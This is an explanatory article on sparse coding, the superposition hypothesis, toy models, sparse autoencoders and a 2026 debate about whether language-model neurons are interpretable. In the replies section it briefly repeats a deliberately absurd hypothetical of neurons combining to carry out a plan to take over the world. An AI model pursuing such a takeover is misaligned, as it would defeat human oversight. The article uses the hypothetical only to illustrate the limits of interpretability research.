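# Sparse dictionary learning as a model of neural representation, and the case that it misses computational structure

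## Activations, neurons and the origin of sparse coding

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe each item in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few patterns, taken from a longer list learned from the same data. In the 1990s two researchers used it to model cells in the visual cortex. Since 2023 it has become a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers in this field apply it to the network's internal states, hoping that the learned patterns match the variables the network uses to compute. Critics object that the patterns may capture regularities in those states and still miss the computation.

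### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, or logit, to every token that might come next. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should score "are" above "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. The difference between the two logits measures this behaviour as a single number.

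Llama is a transformer, a stack of layers that process the text one after another. At every token position the transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as a vector for the token itself, and each layer adds its results to it:

$$r_i = r_{i-1} + h_i + m_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, $h_i$ is what that layer's attention heads add, and $m_i$ is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer adds. An attention head copies information from one token position to another. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", five words back, and only attention heads can carry the information that "athlete" is singular forward to the last position. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and compresses the result back to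 the original size. Each entry in the longer list is the output of one neuron. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and token position for a given input, such as the residual stream at "parents" after layer 10. It is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the dimensions, and the dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends along it. If activations extended further along some direction at plural subjects than at singular ones, that direction would be a candidate for a *feature*, which is a variable that the network represents and uses. In this case,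 the variable would be grammatical number.

A neuron corresponds to the direction of one coordinate axis. Inside an MLP layer those axes are special, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no such special axes, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

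The simplest way to test whether the activation at "parents" encodes whether the noun is singular or plural is with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations from many sentences to separate the two. If the probe succeeds, a linear classifier can recover the information from the activation, but the network may not use it. A high score can also mislead about what a unit represents. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) probed neurons for 1,500 two-word phrases and got a mean score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases.

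Interventions test more directly whether a model uses the information in an activation. In an ablation, the researcher removes part of an activation, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs, and observes the effect on the output. In patching, the replacement comes from another input. For example, the researcher runs the model on "The parent", saves part of the activation at the noun, inserts it into the run on "The parents", and checks whether "is" becomes more likely relative to "are".

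A circuit is a set of network parts and connections that carries out an identifiable computation, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Arora and colleagues tested candidate circuits by ablating neurons and measuring the gap between the logits of the two verb forms. The gap should remain when they ablate every neuron outside the circuit and disappear when they ablate the circuit itself. A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons passed both tests almost perfectly.

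### Why researchers began with neurons, and what went wrong

That result would have surprised many researchers a few years earlier, when the usual view was that neurons make poor units of analysis. Neurons had been the obvious place to start because researchers have far more access to them in an artificial network than neuroscientists have in a brain. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes, researchers can record every neuron in the network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input.

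Early work on image classifiers was encouraging. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied a family of neurons in the network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at different orientations, together covering the full circle. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron stopped firing as its neighbour began to fire. The weights showed how the network builds these detectors from simpler line and curve detectors. The researchers also set the weights of a replacement by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and it behaved much like the original. This is unusually good evidence because it covers what makes the neurons fire, how they arise and what later layers do with them.

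The same network also contained a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle property, and concluded that the neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts. Such polysemantic neurons make circuits especially hard to study. The weight between a wheel detector and a car detector has one meaning, but when two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible links that nobody can examine separately.

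Language models proved even harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and said they had had much less success in understanding them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a small model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues of a small language model whose neurons fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. In May 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described an attempt to have GPT-4 write and score a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or better, which meant that GPT-4 judged them to cover most of a neuron's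 strongest behaviour. Some of the low scores may be due to GPT-4's limits as an explainer, since it wrote worse explanations than people did. OpenAI also cautioned that even a high-scoring explanation might only describe a correlation.

One remedy researchers tried was to build networks whose neurons each had a single meaning. Anthropic reported some progress in June 2022 with a different activation function, but Bricken and colleagues later gave up on the approach. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons still had several meanings.

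The verdict on neurons now looks too harsh. The agreement circuit is evidence against it, and so is Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of the learned units meant to replace it. Neurons are harder to interpret across their whole range, where a neuron's weaker activations split into several unrelated clusters. In 2022 and 2023, though, researchers were looking for directions other than the neuron axes, and neuroscience already had a method for finding them.

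### Sparse coding of natural images

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals, the area known as V1, respond to edges and bars. Each cell covers a small patch of the visual field and prefers one orientation and one scale of detail. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a single principle could account for all of these properties. They guessed that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to describe any one image. They wrote an image patch $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of patterns, $\sum_i a_i \phi_i(x,y)$, and looked for the patterns that minimise

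$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the pixel at position $(x,y)$. Each $\phi_i$ is a pattern, or atom, and the atoms together make up the dictionary. The coefficient $a_i$ is the amount of atom $i$ in this patch. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second term, $S$ is a function that penalizes nonzero coefficients, $\sigma$ is a constant that sets their scale, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that weights the penalty relative to the error. Olshausen and Field tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$ for $S$, with similar results.

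The penalty matters most when the dictionary is *overcomplete*, which Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, define as having more code elements than the input has effective dimensions. In a plane with three atoms of length 1, pointing right, up and along the diagonal between them, the point (1, 1) has infinitely many exact descriptions. It is one unit of "right" plus one unit of "up", or about 1.41 units of the diagonal atom, or a mixture of the two. Reconstruction error is zero for all of these, so only the penalty distinguishes them. With $S = |x|$, and with $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ set to 1, the penalty is 2 for the first description and about 1.41 for the second, so the method selects the single diagonal atom.

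Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm holds the atoms fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise $E$. It then shifts the atoms slightly in the direction that lowers $E$ on average over many patches. It also adjusts the length of every atom, since otherwise it could lower the penalty just by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller.

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components, and it recovered those components. Then they ran it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The dictionary had 192 atoms for 256 pixels, so it was not overcomplete by pixel count, although the algorithm allows overcomplete dictionaries. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the atoms had become small oriented edges and bars at various scales, much like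 the preferred stimuli of simple cells. The match was only approximate, since the atoms were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells. Principal components analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, had produced patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly resembled no known cell.

### Describing data and describing a system

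A low value of $E$ shows that a sparse dictionary describes the data well, but not that the system under study uses its atoms. This gap was obvious in 1996, because the system was a brain and the algorithm had been trained on photographs rather than recordings from neurons. Olshausen and Field remarked that the form of the atoms "simply reflects the fact that natural images contain localized, oriented structures". Artificial systems that compute sparse descriptions of images find edges too, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, gives examples from 2011 and 2014. The case that V1 uses a sparse code therefore had to rest on recordings from real cells and predictions about them. The 1997 paper, whose subtitle still put the claim about V1 as a question, predicted that cells using an overcomplete code should depart slightly from a linear response, as simple cells do.

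The gap is easier to overlook in a neural network, because the data are the network's own activations. Suppose a dictionary for Llama contains an atom that has a high coefficient at plural subjects and helps reconstruct activations on thousands of sentences. The model may still keep a noun's number in one variable and its grammatical role in another, and combine the two to produce "are". The dictionary would then have an atom for the combination only because plural subjects are common in text. No measure of reconstruction can distinguish this case from one in which the model uses a single variable for plural subjects. Ablating the atom is a better test, but not a decisive one, because its direction may overlap with the directions the model uses.

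Most of the dispute over sparse dictionaries is about whether a good description of activations shows what the network uses. Some theory supports this inference. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that networks trained to classify linearly represent the variables underlying their inputs, and that sparse coding can recover these variables if few are present at a time. Their argument requires the inputs to come from such a set of variables, an assumption they call somewhat controversial, and it leaves open what later layers do with the variables. Bricken and colleagues asked whether features might be "just a convenient post-hoc description" and took no side, although similar features in different models inclined them to think features were more than that. The same question arises in neuroscience. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*,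 describes a sparse method that splits the activity of dopamine neurons into one component for the value of a stimulus and one for its salience, and then asks whether such components are the true ones.

In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors, the lists of numbers that older systems used to represent words. Klindt and colleagues report that people could spot the odd word out in a group 71% of the time with the sparse vectors, compared with 57% with the originals. In 2021 Yun and colleagues extended sparse coding to BERT, an early transformer. Interest grew sharply after 2022, when researchers at Anthropic used toy models to argue that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, a situation that suits an overcomplete dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues responded with experiments on sparse autoencoders, small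 networks that learn to rebuild their input from a few active units. In September 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to two small Pythia language models. In October Bricken and colleagues trained them on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons.

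## The hypothesis that networks represent sparse features in superposition

The researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023 thought that single neurons respond to unrelated inputs because the models represent features as overlapping directions, as the toy models do. This theory, usually called the superposition hypothesis, consists of several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

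### Five premises

*Linearity* is the claim that features are directions in activation space. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of that feature:

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $W_i$ is its direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that only the step from feature strengths to the activation has to be linear. A network may need many nonlinear layers to detect that a sentence is sarcastic, but it can still record the result by moving the activation along one direction.

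The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that many of a network's features are directions, and the strong form is that all of them are. Finding another direction supports the weak form but adds little support for the strong one. A network with a hundred thousand linear features could still represent other variables in curved arrangements, or have knowledge that it does not explicitly represent anywhere.

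*Superposition*, in the narrow sense, is the claim that features outnumber dimensions. A 100-dimensional space has at most 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents 500 features in it must let some overlap. *Sparsity* is the claim that only a few features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since a paragraph about cheese-making involves hardly any of the people, places, programming languages and turns of phrase that a model can recognize.

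*Monosemanticity* is the claim that each feature has a single meaning, such as "Arabic text", that a person could understand by looking at that feature alone. This is a separate assumption from superposition, though discussions of superposition often take it for granted. A network might store all its variables as sparse directions and still have some that make sense only as steps in a calculation, such as a running count of how many times it has repeated an operation, which need not correspond to anything in the text. A "single meaning" is also hard to define, because "dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds.

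*Completeness* is the claim that a long enough list of features would describe the whole network. It requires the strong form of linearity, because the list would leave out anything the network represents nonlinearly. Some AI safety proposals depend on completeness because they involve listing all of a model's features and checking whether any is dangerous.

A sparse autoencoder needs much less than this. It reconstructs activations by adding up directions, so it needs the weak form of linearity. It also needs sparsity, because its training favours descriptions with few active latents, which would be wrong if most of the network's features were active at once. Superposition is the reason for giving it more latents than the activation has dimensions. It does not need monosemanticity or completeness. A latent could match a variable that the network uses even if people can't make sense of the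 texts that activate it. But researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by how easily people can interpret their latents, which makes monosemanticity a standard of success even where nobody has argued for it.

These premises are harder to test because researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues discuss three working definitions and lean tentatively towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. This definition comes close to assuming monosemanticity, since it implies that features would correspond to neurons in a large enough network.

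### Toy models

It is difficult to check for superposition in a real network because nobody knows in advance what its features are. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by building very small networks and making up the features themselves. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is a feature by construction. A feature is zero with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a shorter list of $m$ numbers and then rebuild the original:

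$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that the network assigns to feature $i$. To rebuild that feature, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with the same direction, which gives a reading of how strongly the feature seems to be present. It then adds a constant $b_i$, the bias, and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A negative bias therefore acts as a threshold, because any reading too small to overcome it comes out as zero. Training minimises the squared error,

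$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is a weight for the importance of feature $i$. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a purely linear version without the ReLU.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network always kept the five most important features, gave them perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. Principal components analysis would give much the same solution. The ReLU network did the same when all the features were active all the time. When the features became sparser, it began to represent more than five of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, and the most important ones followed as sparsity increased further. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

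The first shared arrangement to appear was the antipodal pair, in which two features have exactly opposite directions. If only one is active, with strength 1, the reading for the other is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The two features can therefore share one dimension without interference as long as they are never active together. If both are active with equal strength, they cancel out and the network loses both. The linear version has no ReLU to remove the −1, so it gains nothing from this arrangement.

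These experiments established that ordinary training can produce superposition. The researchers had chosen the features themselves, so they could compare them with the directions the network learned. In work on real networks, the true features are always in doubt. But sparsity and a fixed list of features were assumptions of the experiments, not results. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that real networks act as noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks in which each feature would have its own neuron, but they said it was very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks.

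### Five features in two dimensions

One example in "Toy Models of Superposition" has five features and two dimensions. When the features are dense, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and does not represent the other three. When they are sufficiently sparse, it represents all five, with directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Features A, B, C, D and E go round the pentagon in that order, and each direction has length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so their dot product is cos 72°, or about 0.31. Directions that are not neighbours are 144° apart, with a dot product of about −0.81. When several features are active, their contributions to each reading add. In the table, every active feature has strength 1.

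| Reading for | Only A active | A and B active | A and C active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, its neighbours B and E each get a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes both, and the ReLU removes the negative readings for C and D. The bias also lowers the reading for A to 0.69, but the network can compensate by using longer vectors. When two neighbours such as A and B are active, their readings are somewhat too high, but all the others are negative, so the error is not serious.

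The arrangement fails when A and C are active together. Each has a reading of only 0.19, while B, which lies between them and is inactive, has a reading of 0.62. The threshold that worked before now removes the two active features and keeps the inactive one. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the same mistake with a network that has "dog" and "heart" active together and might treat the result as "apple".

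The directions of A and C add up to exactly the direction of B multiplied by 0.62, so A and C together produce the same activation as a weaker B alone. No method of reading the features from that activation could distinguish the two cases. A sparse coding algorithm would represent it as 0.62 of B, because it penalizes one small coefficient less than two large ones. That is the right answer only if B alone is a more common cause of the activation than A and C together.

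How often this happens depends on sparsity. Suppose the five features are independent and each is active on 5% of inputs. Two or more are then active together on about 2% of inputs, and only half of the possible pairs are harmful ones like A and C. If each feature is instead active on half of inputs, two or more are active together on 81% of them, which is too often for the pentagon to be useful.

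Real activations have many more dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 (1/√4,096), either positive or negative. If 100 other features are active with strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel, and the resulting noise in any one reading is about 0.16. With 1,000 active features, the noise is about 0.5, enough to make a single reading unreliable. The noise therefore depends mainly on how many features are active at once, and much less on how many the network can represent in total.

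### Evidence that features are directions

All of this assumes linearity, and the oldest evidence for it comes from word vectors. Elhage and colleagues cite an example in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" leads to the vector for "queen". This works if gender and royalty each have a direction that stays roughly the same from word to word. Researchers have also found a singular–plural direction in word vectors. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are evidence too, since each is a neuron, and a neuron is a direction along a coordinate axis.

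There is also a theoretical argument for linear features. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and a later neuron can read a linear feature with a single dot product. The network would need extra layers to recover the same information from a nonlinear form. Elhage and colleagues grant that a network can store features nonlinearly, but argue from intuition that this would usually be inefficient.

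Interventions are stronger evidence than correlations of this kind. In 2024 Anthropic artificially increased the activity of a learned feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside its model Claude. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that Claude then brought the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant, until the researchers reversed the change. Later parts of the model evidently responded to the feature's direction in a way that fits its label. But the experiment does not show what the direction does at its normal strength, and it covers only one of a very large number of directions.

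Together, these results make a good case for the weak form of linearity. The strong form is harder to test. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and that a nonlinear representation can be redescribed as a linear one with stranger features. Defending the strong form this way gives up monosemanticity, because the stranger features may have no simple meaning.

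### Cammarata's rereading of the cat-and-car neuron

Until recently, most researchers accepted superposition as the explanation for neurons with several meanings, and the main dispute was about linearity. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation had been a mistake. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. In it he is partly criticizing his own earlier research, since he worked on *Zoom In*, the 2020 study of InceptionV1, and started the 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of neurons.

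Cammarata looked again at the grid of images for the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and asked what single thing it might show. Olah and colleagues had found no common property in these images, and AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* still uses the neuron as its example of a unit that several separate features can activate. In a passage quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata says it was obvious almost at once that the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face has this shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

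Several of the idea's predictions about other images hold. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes inhibit it. These cases are stronger evidence than the original grid, because a mixture of cat and car detectors would not be expected to respond to a pool table. But an account based on one shape must also explain the cat legs, and it does not make the original description false. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

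In a second example from *Zoom In*, which matters more for superposition, Olah and Cammarata had found in 2019 a car feature whose connections seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also says it was the only such circuit he saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a vision model lacks the later readout needed to count as superposition.

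Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. When the researchers first studied its last layer, almost none of the neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata added architectural improvements that others had developed to help deep layers learn, kept the model size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds. The toy models suggest that a network with too few neurons would instead use the same neurons for unrelated features. But the toy features were independent by design, so the network had no coarser category to represent, whereas real cars resemble one another.

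For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related inputs during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the end result would find two seemingly unrelated triggers. In other cases the connection is hard to see. Cammarata found a neuron that fired on words with "pr", on strings of Base64 (a way of encoding data as text) and on some Bengali. When he decoded the Base64 strings, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

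Evidence from sparse autoencoders seems to point the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they found more curve detectors in the early layers of the original network and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. Cammarata's account is compatible with these results. If a neuron responds to V shapes in general, a method that looks for sparse patterns may well divide its activity into one part for cats and another for cars, since the two rarely appear together. The split would reflect a real pattern in the images, but the network might still be using a single variable for the shape.

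### The audit of language models

Cammarata extends the argument to language models with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its neurons can take negative as well as positive values, so he counts the two ends of each neuron's range separately, as "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. When he looked more closely at strong activations in smaller samples, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

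He is open about how much these numbers depend on choices, such as how weak an activation must be before an auditor ignores it and whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to people connected with him, and an auditor could call that one job or several. Some apparent second jobs came from the tools. One neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated triggers because the tool examined only the preceding text. Cammarata noticed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next.

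News reports placed the 90% beside a figure from his OpenAI project, where only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The two figures are not comparable, mainly because they come from different tests. The OpenAI project scored GPT-4's explanations, whereas the audit checks whether a pole has one main job. The older figure also counts whole neurons and is for GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. Even within the OpenAI project, the figure was much lower under a stricter cut-off. Thezvi, who is broadly sympathetic to the essay, also warns against treating the difference as a like-for-like improvement.

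Cammarata told the Hindustan Times that, using modern AI tools, he now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points in either direction. The model has not changed since 2023, so the difference between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools and a different standard. Nobody has yet worked out how much is due to each.

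### Replies to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this standard. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The looseness is a problem because, if "one main job, often with small related offshoots" is enough, an inventive enough observer can nearly always find a theme. Predicting which new inputs will activate the neuron, as Cammarata did with the V shape, guards against this, but the headline percentages do not measure how often such predictions succeed.

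Nanda also doubts that researchers can guarantee a full picture of what a neuron does, even if they understand part of it. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might help carry out a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A correct label for each neuron leaves out what combinations of neurons do. The same objection applies to a list of sparse autoencoder latents.

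Others were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. His estimate is compatible with the 90% figure, because someone could know the main function of most neurons and still understand very little about how they work together.

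Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a companion paper on 10 November that supplies some of the missing evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks on every run. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so most of the effect of these neurons comes from their strongest activations. This answers part of the objection that a neuron's weaker activations are a jumble, because they appear to matter much less to the output.

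They then grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits the neuron was taking part in. Most neurons had a single such group, or one group with far more effect than the rest. Finally they had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested these in three ways:

- A judge model that had read the description could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
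- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Of these tests, the simulation is the most demanding, because a vague description would predict activations at the wrong tokens and with the wrong strengths. Telling a neuron's passages from random text is easier, since a description that captured only the neuron's most common use could do well. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

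Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examines how neurons affect the model's output. It came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where much of the case for superposition originated. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", which links triggers that otherwise look unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

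In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is evidence against the idea that unrelated features share neurons. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, apart from its size and sign, so if it served two unrelated features, we would expect that vector to contribute to both every time the neuron fired. The strength of this evidence depends on the method for reading concepts from a vector, which could miss a contribution that does not resemble any familiar word.

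### Polysemanticity without superposition, and the reverse

Much of the argument over the essay confuses polysemanticity, a property of a single neuron, with superposition, a property of a whole representation, although the two can occur separately.

Polysemanticity can arise even when there are no more features than dimensions. Suppose two neurons that can take negative values represent two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, yet the first neuron responds equally to both features. A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the relevant concept. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The examples would look random to someone who has hardly studied thermodynamics, even though the direction has a single meaning. Cammarata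 says he has come to think of neurons as controlling what passes through the network. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" and prefers to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

Superposition can also exist when every neuron has one clear meaning. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, which all add their outputs to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. That is 192 neurons per dimension, not counting what the attention heads add. If only one neuron in a hundred contributed its own feature, the stream would contain 3,072 features by the last layer, and their directions would have to overlap. Evidence that each neuron has one clear meaning therefore counts against superposition inside MLP layers, but not in the residual stream.

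The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so breaking it into parts requires a set of directions from somewhere else. One source is the vectors that the network's neurons add to it, which already form an overcomplete dictionary fixed by the weights. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes using these vectors more practical than it once seemed. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its dictionary from the activations alone.

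## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts each activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the activation from that list. Each number is the activity of one latent, and each latent has its own direction in activation space. These directions make up the dictionary, and nobody specifies in advance what any latent should mean.

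### The training loop

The researcher first chooses one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, then runs the model on ordinary text and saves the activation at every token. Cunningham and colleagues trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

For each activation $h$, the SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

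The first equation, the encoder, subtracts a learned constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the input. For each latent, it takes the dot product of the result with that latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. It then adds the latent's bias and applies the ReLU function, as the toy networks did to read their features.

The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the atom of one latent. If latent 7 has activity 3, latent 12 has activity 0.5 and all the others are zero, the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is three times atom 7, plus half of atom 12, plus the constant vector.

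The SAE then gets a score, which training tries to lower:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction rewards accuracy, and on its own it would favour using every latent that helped even slightly. The other term, the L1 penalty, adds up the activities of all the latents and rewards keeping them low. The researcher sets $\lambda$ to decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Penalizing the number of active latents, known as L0, would be more natural, but that number changes only in whole steps, so it doesn't indicate which small change to the weights would help.

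Finally, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It also keeps every atom at length 1, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field controlled the length of theirs. Then it repeats the process with the next batch of activations.

Many latents can stop responding to any input during training, after which they no longer receive useful updates. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead latents to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions, and by training the dead latents to predict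 what the others failed to rebuild.

The loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activation. Bricken and colleagues point out that a latent's effects on those layers are therefore useful as a test. If a latent that responds to Arabic text also makes the model more likely to produce Arabic text, the match is not something the autoencoder was trained to produce.

### One pass instead of a search

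An SAE has the same kind of dictionary and loss as classical sparse coding, but its encoder computes the coefficients in a single pass, using the same weights for every input. Classical sparse coding has no encoder and searches for the best coefficients separately for each input.

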